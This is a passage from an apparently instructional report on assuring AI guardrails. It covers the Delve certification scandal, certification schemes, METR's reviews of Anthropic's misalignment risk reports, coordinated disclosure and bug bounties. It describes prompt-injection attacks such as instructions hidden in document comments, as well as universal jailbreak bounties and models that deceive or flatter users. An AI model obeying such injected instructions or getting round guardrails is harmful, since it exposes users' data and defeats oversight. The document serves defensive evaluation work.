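A certificate is worth little if nobody checked the evidence for it. In March 2026, the press reported on an anonymous post accusing Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications, of faking much of that evidence. The American Bazaar quotes claims that Delve gave customers "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened" and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks. In the post, titled *Delve*, DeepDelver also published what they described as leaked reports and alleged that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

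Delve disputes the claims and says its clients' reports are similar because they use standard industry templates, according to the newsletter 1 Smart Business Story. Templates could well explain why many reports describe a company's controls in identical words, but not why an auditor's conclusion would be written before the audit. The file histories of the draft reports could help settle whether that happened. Several clients said they were moving to rival platforms, and Delve later left Y Combinator, one of its investors, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance.

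The clients may suffer even if they believed their certificates were genuine. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be held liable for it.

Someone willing to invent board minutes could also invent a findings table, but the table would be easier to check than the minutes because a second tester could rerun the stored messages.

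### Were certified websites more trustworthy?

Even when certifiers are honest, the companies that seek a badge may be worse than those that don't. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looked for this effect in the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. It used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose automated systems visited sites, gave each one a single-use email address, counted the resulting junk mail and checked downloads for spyware.

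Among about half a million popular sites, 924 had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. In SiteAdvisor's data, 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for site popularity and type, and when he looked only at complex sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups.

A seal should increase a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal.

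Edelman blames lax checks and TRUSTe's income from the sites it certified. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on their own statements about their practices. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything. Its membership also seems to have become less trustworthy. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. That comparison is less certain because Edelman applied recent ratings to the old membership lists.

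TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an earlier version of the study, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides' figures could be right. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy but did not limit junk mail or bundled spyware, so a site could improve its privacy policy, earn the seal and go on sending hundreds of emails a week. Visitors may have trusted the seal for things it never covered, as a bank might with a SOC 2 report. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him some reason to favour its ratings.

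BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, did better. It required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and to follow about three dozen rules, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there would still have been about a 7% chance of a result this good if its members had been no better than other sites. A careful badge may be informative, but it is slow to award. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

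### Publishing results without a verdict

In two American programmes, a respected tester publishes detailed results and leaves the judgement to readers. NIST has run its face-recognition tests continuously since 2017. A developer submits a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer hasn't seen. It then publishes the error rates under the developer's name, with no pass mark. NIST holds the rate of false matches fixed and compares how often programs fail to match two photographs of the same person. This avoids the problem with GuardionAI's leaderboard, where each guardrail had a different false-positive rate.

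The detail let NIST find differences that a badge for average accuracy would have hidden. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others, although the best algorithms showed much smaller differences. The study did not include Amazon's Rekognition, a cloud service that Amazon had said could not easily go through NIST's test. The same obstacle would apply to a guardrail that runs only on its vendor's servers.

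Vendors soon learned to cite the most flattering column of a results table. In 2021 Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, cited a top-ten place in a test that compared pairs of photographs as proof of its accuracy. But police use Clearview to search a database of billions of photographs. Clearview did well in NIST's search test a month later, so its product may have deserved the praise, but its first announcement relied on the wrong test. IntelliVision went further and advertised "zero" bias, although NIST's published figures for its software allegedly contradicted the claim.

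MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, tests products that detect intruders on computer networks. Its staff re-enact the methods of a real hacking group, using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and record what each product detects at each step. MITRE publishes these records without scores or rankings, and vendors produce their own. After the 2024 round, Microsoft announced 100% detection across all attack stages. A stage contains many steps, so a product can detect something in every stage and still miss individual steps. Vendors can also adjust their settings during the evaluation and try again. MITRE marks any detection that followed such a change, but vendors can omit the mark from their advertisements.

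The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all stayed out of the 2025 round, saying they wanted to use their resources on other work. Their explanation is believable, since preparing for the evaluation takes engineers away from the product, but a buyer can't tell a busy vendor from one that expects a bad result. A voluntary programme can lose the vendors whose results buyers most want to see.

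### The case for badges

A bank with 200 suppliers can't study 200 findings tables, and a small firm may have nobody who understands a confidence interval. A badge takes a moment to check. All holders of a badge are held to the same standard, whereas two vendors' tables may come from tests of very different difficulty. A clear threshold also gives weak vendors something to work towards. TRUSTe said that every member had to change something, which suggests that even a lenient scheme can lead to some improvement.

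Tables are also easier to quote selectively than badges, which cover the whole test. Suppose a guardrail truly catches 90% of every kind of attack, and its table has 20 rows, each showing the result for 50 attacks of one kind. The chance that at least one row will show 98% or better is about 50%, so the vendor could well advertise 98% without writing anything false.

These are good reasons to have a short summary that a non-expert can use. They don't justify hiding the results behind it.

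### A scoped opinion with the table attached

A full SOC 2 Type II report combines an overall verdict with detailed findings. It gives the accountant's opinion, then lists the controls, the accountant's tests and any exceptions. Vendors usually show the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, though anyone can see the SOC 2 logo. Brundage and colleagues, who include two AIUC employees, recommend a standard report covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

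METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an opinion can convey much more than a badge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The section on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) divides the argument into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's defences would probably limit any harm. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

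Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A risk that is low only for that reason may rise when the next model is more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A badge would have had to reduce these findings to a pass or a fail, and either would have misled readers.

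METR (2026) had reached a similar opinion in May. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found that the company's February report did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

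Readers still have to take some of this on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. Still, readers might not have heard about a review that Anthropic blocked.

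Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing claims about whether an AI system might try to escape human control, because researchers have no settled way to measure this. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that standards can develop. Guardrails are easier to judge, since an evaluator can count how many attacks get through. But people disagree about which attacks to use and how many tries to allow, and a published table lets them see how a different choice would have changed the result.

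For Wardgate, the evaluator could put a short opinion above the table:

> The tests support the claim that Wardgate 2.4 stops at least 99% of single prompt-injection attempts like those in the sample. They do not support the claim that it blocks at most 1% of harmless messages. They refute the claim that it stops 99% of attacks when the attacker can try 50 versions of each. The tests covered only English. This opinion lapses if the vendor changes the detector or its default cut-off.

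A buyer in a hurry can read those five sentences, and the bank's security staff can read the table. If the vendor also wants a logo, the contract can require that the logo show the version number and link to both the sentences and the table.

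## Coordinated disclosure in stages

Wardgate's findings table omits the attacks that still worked on version 2.4.1. Under coordinated disclosure, the evaluator and the vendor share information about such attacks in stages, with a wider group each time.

### From private report to public detail

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, meaning how a vendor receives reports of flaws and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, where staff investigate a report and repair the flaw. The whole process usually has six steps:

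1. **Report.** The finder privately sends the vendor the version tested, the steps to reproduce the flaw and its likely effects.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report. OpenAI (2025) aims to do this within three business days.
3. **Triage.** The vendor reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and decides how urgently to repair it.
4. **Repair.** The vendor writes and tests a fix. If that will take a while, it may offer a workaround, such as turning off a feature.
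5. **Advisory.** The vendor tells customers which versions have the flaw and what to do. The advisory often includes a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of flaws.
6. **Public detail.** The finder explains how the flaw works, so that others can check the repair and look for similar flaws.

A finder may need a coordinator's help if the vendor doesn't answer or if many vendors' products have the same flaw. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to contact the vendor. They usually send the vendor and the finder a draft of the public notice one or two weeks before publishing it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows staff to tell trusted outsiders, including other vendors, about the flaw early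 if they can contribute to the solution. CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's statement when the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment.

### How long to wait

Since October 2000, CERT/CC has published vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

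Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw. If the vendor releases a repair in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, allows 120 days.

| | Normal limit | If attackers are using the flaw | Extensions |
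| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably shorter | Negotiable |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely repair | 7 days | Up to 14 days, if the vendor commits to a repair by then |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Project Zero adopted its disclosure deadline after its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some vendors never repaired the flaw. By July 2025, vendors working under the deadline had repaired about 96% of 2,131 flaws in time. Google made this comparison itself, and vendors may also have become faster for other reasons, but the difference is large. Project Zero also found that attackers regularly discover the same flaws as researchers, so a flaw can be dangerous even if the finder and the vendor keep it secret.

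A disclosure deadline doesn't guarantee that a vendor will repair a flaw in time. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and vendors had repaired by 3 November. The median repair took 42 days. Six other flaws had passed their deadline without a repair, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

The page is part of a trial in which Project Zero names the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) explains that a supplier's fix doesn't protect anyone until device makers have put it in their products and users have installed the update, so early notice lets device makers prepare.

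The main objection to deadlines is that they can expose users to attack before a repair exists. Project Zero replies that publishing a few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers, because a report typically describes only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have built the whole attack without the report.

That reply is weaker than it was in 2019. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, so users may get very little time to respond.

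The reply also doesn't apply to most guardrail bypasses. A message that gets past Wardgate is already a complete attack, and anyone can paste it into the bank's chatbot. An evaluator of a guardrail should therefore keep a firm deadline for announcing that a flaw exists and how serious it is, but withhold the attack text until customers have the repair.

### What is different about flaws in AI

An attack on an AI system may work only sometimes, so a vendor can easily dismiss a valid report. If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts and the vendor's engineer tries it five times, the engineer has a 90% chance of seeing no successes and may then close the report. The finder therefore needs to state the number of attempts, the number of successes and the settings.

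Some AI flaws also have no patch. If prompt injection can't be fully prevented, as David C argued, a vendor can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't promise to remove the weakness within 90 days or any longer deadline. And one flaw may affect many vendors, because their products share models, training data or open-source components, and the finder may not know who all of those vendors are.

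Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last revised in August 2026, deals with these differences by separating security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Under the policy, a security vulnerability is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon give attackers real help, and has a specific, feasible fix. These include ordinary security holes and a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. Transluce generally tells the developer first. For publicly available products, it normally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

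Behavioural flaws include most other problems with what a model says and does, such as deception, hate speech and flattering users instead of correcting them. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about them before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it before a delayed publication, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

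The distinction works well for some of the problems an evaluator might find in Wardgate. A fault that lets an ordinary account switch off the filter is clearly a security vulnerability. If Wardgate blocks too many harmless messages from people writing in a second language, that is a behavioural flaw, and the evaluator has little reason to delay publishing it, since publication would help buyers but not attackers.

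A trick that gets most prompt injections past Wardgate is harder to classify. It is dangerous enough to count as a security vulnerability, but the definition also requires a specific fix, and there may not be one. Universal jailbreaks may not have one either, yet the policy names them as security vulnerabilities. In doubtful cases it seems better to classify by danger, because an attacker can use the trick whether or not the vendor can fix it.

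Transluce may withhold some attack strings (the exact texts that got through), even from the developer. An evaluator that holds back a random sample can use it to check whether the repair stops more than the texts in the report. Transluce may also withhold details that would mainly help criminals, especially if anyone can download the flawed model, since nobody can patch every copy.

Wardgate's evaluator could adopt most of this policy but would need to add a publication date, because the 60-day limit doesn't cover unreleased products. Transluce also acknowledges that a confidentiality agreement may stop it from following the policy at all. The contract for a pre-launch test should therefore state when the evaluator may publish a flaw, including one the vendor hasn't fixed.

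### Standard reports, a coordination centre and safe harbour

Many people who find AI flaws have no contract and no obvious place to send a report. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), they commonly either email the developer and never hear what happened, or shame the company on social media. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes a better system. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

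Finders would fill in a standard flaw report, giving the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. Developers would set up a reporting programme that accepts safety flaws as well as security ones and lets people report anonymously. An email address isn't enough, because the developer can't easily sort the reports or discuss them with an anonymous sender.

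A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it, such as the model's developer, the companies hosting it and the makers of applications built on it. It would also decide how long to keep sensitive flaws secret. This is the most ambitious part of the plan and probably the most useful for guardrails. A researcher who gets past one guardrail could report the method once, and the centre would have to work out which of several hundred vendors to tell. The centre would also hold working attacks on unpatched products, which would make it an attractive target for hackers. In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

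Developers have since built some of the reporting channels. OpenAI's process for assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, but in March 2026 the company opened a separate programme that pays for accepted reports of safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September with six reports, commits the company to disclosing some cases in which its own models misbehave. These disclosures give the public information it would not otherwise have, though OpenAI chooses what to report. The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy.

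The last proposal is safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. The terms of service for AI products often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which safety research may require. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage this research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws. A company can impose a ban without legal action, and the ban stops the research immediately.

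In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. A lawyer at HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 to fill the gap (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. Research done for extortion doesn't count as good faith under HackerOne's rules.

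The framework is voluntary, so it protects researchers least at the companies that most dislike criticism. Older security rules can also fit AI poorly. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful attempt may be enough to prove a security hole, but showing that a guardrail fails 2% of the time takes hundreds of attacks, and an automated system might well close the researcher's account before they finish. When Wardgate goes on sale, the vendor's policy should allow repeated testing up to a stated number of messages and promise not to close accounts or sue over testing within that limit.

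### AI-found flaws in 2026

Reporting systems are under strain because AI now finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft repaired a record 622 flaws in its July update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that one AI model had found. Outages in November at companies including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase suggest that hurried repairs are now causing failures too. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the number of patches has peaked.

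OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each flaw found by AI before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI keeps reports private at first and sets no deadline, but may publish if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or act with reasonable care, or if OpenAI decides that the public interest requires it. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI says its models will probably find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to repair.

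Simple arithmetic supports OpenAI's concern. Suppose a program's volunteer maintainers receive 30 valid reports a month and can fix ten of the reported flaws, in order of arrival. The 45th report would arrive after six weeks and wait three months for a fix. The backlog would keep growing, so every later report would miss a 90-day deadline.

Still, Project Zero's researchers had already tried working without deadlines and got poor results. A better answer to the backlog is to fix the worst flaws first and apply deadlines only to those. If at most a third of the 30 reports were serious, the volunteers in this example could fix every serious flaw within about a month.

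The largest test of coordinated disclosure in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs over 70% of websites. In August, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. This is an argument against long delays, because a hostile team may also find a flaw that two friendly teams found separately.

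OpenAI and its partners spent two months secretly preparing a repair. They planned to publish the flaws and the patches together on 21 October, but Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the process broke down at the end. Many websites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out.

The next day, Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, described the five-stage process that OpenAI had drawn from the experience:

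1. The program's maintainers, the finders and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a repair. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get a head start. A hosting company might test a workaround, for example.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the repair and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
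5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a vulnerability before public disclosure, based on whether each one protects others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the information its job requires.

Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties in this way, because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about who to include. Each policy makes sense for the cases it was designed for. Sharing early is worth the risk when one flaw affects most of the web and hosting companies can shield millions of sites, but it makes less sense for a flaw in one guardrail with three customers. OpenAI hasn't settled how long the secrecy should last, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice.

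### A serious flaw 40 days before launch

Suppose that 40 days before Wardgate's launch, the evaluator finds that Wardgate ignores comments in the margins of uploaded documents. The bank's chatbot reads those comments, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. The evaluator has 60 documents that get past Wardgate this way. The flaw comes from an open-source document reader that other guardrails also use. The bank and two other firms plan to start using Wardgate on launch day.

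| Day | What happens | Who is told | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −40 | The evaluator reports the flaw with 40 of the 60 documents, chosen at random | The vendor gets full details, apart from the other 20 documents | Nothing |
| −37 | The vendor reproduces the flaw and traces it to the document reader | The reader's maintainers and CERT/CC get full details | Nothing |
| −35 | The vendor warns its early customers | The bank and the two other firms learn which feature to avoid | Nothing |
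| −25 | The first repair stops all 40 documents but lets through 9 of the 20 the evaluator kept | Early customers learn that the repair isn't ready | Nothing |
| −12 | A second repair stops all 60 documents in a new set | The vendor gets the result | Nothing |
| −10 | The vendor decides to launch on time | Early customers hear the decision | Nothing |
| 0 | Wardgate goes on sale | All buyers can see the findings table | Testers found a serious flaw, the vendor repaired it, and details will follow by day 38 |
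| 8 | The maintainers release their repair | Everyone | Advisories with the affected versions, the severity and a CVE number |
| 38 | The evaluator publishes the details | Everyone | How the flaw works, with a few example documents |

CERT/CC's 45 days run from the first attempt to contact the maintainers, on day −37, to day 8. During that time, CERT/CC can warn other guardrail vendors that use the reader. The further 30 days follow Project Zero's practice and give customers of all these products time to update. If attackers began using the flaw earlier, the advisories would go out at once, with a workaround if the repair wasn't ready.

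The first repair failed because it only searched comments for suspicious phrases from the 40 documents. Without the other 20 documents, the evaluator might have passed it. The second repair sends comments through the main detector, like any other text. It stopped all 60 new documents, which supports the claim that fewer than about 5% of similar attacks still get through, if the documents are varied enough to count as independent.

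The message to early customers has to be useful without revealing the attack. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, so the message shouldn't mention comments or the document reader:

> Independent testers have found a serious flaw in Wardgate's document scanning. Please do not rely on this feature during your trial. We are working on a repair, and the testers will check it. We will tell you at least 10 days before launch whether the date has changed. Please keep this message confidential.

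The launch could easily have slipped. Of the 57 repairs on Project Zero's 2026 list, only 27 took 40 days or less. A small vendor that controls its own releases may be faster than a phone maker, but Wardgate's vendor needed two attempts, and a third would probably have run past launch day. The second repair could also have made Wardgate block many more harmless documents, and correcting that would have taken further work.

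If the repair isn't ready on day −10, the vendor can postpone the launch or sell Wardgate with document scanning turned off. Selling it without scanning is honest only if the vendor also changes its advertised claim, which covers Wardgate "with document scanning on", and the bank stops its chatbot from reading uploaded documents. To discourage the vendor from launching with the flaw and repairing it later, the contract should let the evaluator announce on launch day that Wardgate has a serious unrepaired flaw in document scanning, without explaining how to exploit it.

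## Bug bounties for security and safety flaws

A bug bounty keeps other people looking for flaws in Wardgate after a contracted evaluator finishes a few weeks of testing. The vendor can begin with a few invited testers before launch and open the bounty to the public later.

### How a bounty works

The rules start with the scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that the vendor will pay for. Eligibility rules say who may take part, and often exclude the vendor's own staff and people in countries under sanctions. The vendor also sets the proof it needs and publishes a reward table. Wardgate's might look like this:

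| Flaw | Proof required | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider can read customers' messages or switch off the filter | Steps that work on a fresh test account | £5,000 |
| One method makes the chatbot reveal most planted secrets | The method works on at least 8 of 10 new secrets, with 50 tries at each | £3,000 |
| A method makes the chatbot reveal one planted secret | The method works on one new secret within 50 tries | £300 |
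| Wardgate often blocks an ordinary kind of customer message | 20 realistic examples, at least 10 of them blocked | £200 |

The last row is there because a guardrail that blocked every message would survive any search for bypasses.

Triage for a bounty takes more work than in ordinary coordinated disclosure, because the vendor must also check that each flaw is in scope and that nobody has reported it before. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. This causes arguments, because the second finder can't see the first report and may suspect that the vendor invented it. Wardgate's vendor could show the second finder the date and title of the earlier report.

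The rules also cover publication. If a programme pays only people who agree never to publish, the vendor can use it to suppress unfavourable findings. People who find flaws in Wardgate should be free to publish on the timetable the vendor has already accepted for coordinated disclosure.

### From a few testers to everyone

A vendor usually widens a bounty in stages so that it can repair the easy flaws before a crowd arrives.

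| Stage | Testers | What must be ready first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited test of the pre-launch build | 10 to 20 people | A fixed build with invented data, written permission to attack it, and scoring that the vendor has tried out |
| Larger private programme | 100 to 200 applicants | Repairs for the serious flaws already found, a reward budget, and a named person who replies within a few days |
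| Open programme | Anyone | A quick way to send repairs to every customer, public rules, and a plan for handling a sudden rush of reports |

A penetration test should come before a bug bounty. Otherwise the vendor will pay bounties for flaws that two testers would have found in their first week.

A bounty can attract a rush of reports as soon as it opens. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023). A company the size of Wardgate's vendor might need weeks to repair 14 flaws, while other hunters would find the same ones and expect to be paid.

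Private groups of testers can also continue after the public programme opens. GitHub (2023) gave its invited researchers more access to features still in testing. The weakness of a private stage is that the vendor picks the testers, so an outside evaluator should choose at least some of the testers for Wardgate.

### Why safety flaws are hard to price

Bounties are harder to price for guardrail bypasses than for a security flaw that lets one bank read another bank's messages through Wardgate. That flaw is undisputed, works every time and can be removed with one repair, whereas people may disagree about whether a bypass is a flaw, it may work only some of the time, and one repair may not remove it.

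The vendor first has to decide how much harm a bypass does, which can range from embarrassment when a chatbot is tricked into rudeness to danger when it reveals account details. The success rate also matters. OpenAI pays for prompt injections against its agents only if they work at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check, since an engineer who tries such an attack ten times will almost certainly see it succeed. But under this rule, a researcher who found an attack on Wardgate that works 2% of the time would earn nothing, even though an attacker could repeat it until it worked.

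It is also unclear when two bypasses are the same flaw. If Wardgate's vendor paid £500 for every message that got through, someone with one good trick could have an AI model reword it 200 times and claim £100,000. If the vendor paid once for each trick, bounty hunters would argue about what counts as a new one. The vendor could treat two reports as duplicates if one repair stops both, but some bypasses have no complete repair. OpenAI gave this reason for leaving model safety issues out of its bounty in 2023, saying they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

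### What AI vendors pay for and exclude

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) provides the most thorough evidence on vendors' rules. Piao, Li and Woods took 264 companies from the analyst firm Gartner's lists of AI products and searched their websites, the main bounty platforms and the files in which websites publish security contacts. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws, and sorted the text of those 48 by theme. Two researchers separately labelled a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed. They also used archived pages to trace how the rules changed up to August 2025.

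About 40% of the companies paid for reports of flaws and 36% had no public way to report one at all. The rest accepted reports without paying or simply gave a contact address. Among the policies that mentioned AI, vendors were much more willing to accept familiar security problems than misbehaviour by the model:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to private data | 9 | 0 |
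| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The most common reasons vendors gave for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said the flaw couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

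Google's argument is reasonable for a general chatbot, but it doesn't really work for a guardrail vendor, whose customers buy the product to stop these attacks. If Wardgate's bounty excluded bypasses, it would cover flaws in the login page but not failures of the protection Wardgate advertises.

Only 33 programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid their ordinary rates, nine paid more than they did for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a traditional one. The exclusions also poorly match the harms that people report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents in the study, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of these problems.

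Vendors' published rules don't always match what they do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a flaw involving prompt injection even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues had no access to private programmes, and they warn that their results may not apply to small vendors that build on other companies' models. Many guardrail vendors are probably in that group.

### Anthropic's bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers

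Anthropic has run the best-documented bounty for a guardrail, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are AI models that check what a user sends to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The bounty was for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method for getting detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

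*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited round, which HackerOne helped to run. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for experience, free time and ethical judgement. Of those invited, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over two months (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

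Each tester had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards, and the answer passed if it scored at least half that model's average. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. For most of the round, testers could see which answers had passed and try once more.

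Testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000, an average of about $20 per estimated hour, though many testers presumably earned little or nothing.

Two details make this result less impressive. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website, so no company could have sold it in that form. One report also seemed to succeed, but the researchers found that a software error had let testers receive some text after the classifier had flagged it. They blamed the software around the classifier and did not count the report. Excluding it makes sense in a study of the classifier, but a bank that bought the whole product would count it as a failure, and Wardgate's rules should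 too.

The public round ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

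On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later rewarded all four winners, paying $55,000 in total. The money may have attracted the people who succeeded, or the participants may have needed five days to succeed.

Scoring was again a problem because the AI grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had failed only the last level. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants got instant feedback, whereas a criminal would have to try following an answer to find out whether it was correct. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week.

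### What later programmes changed

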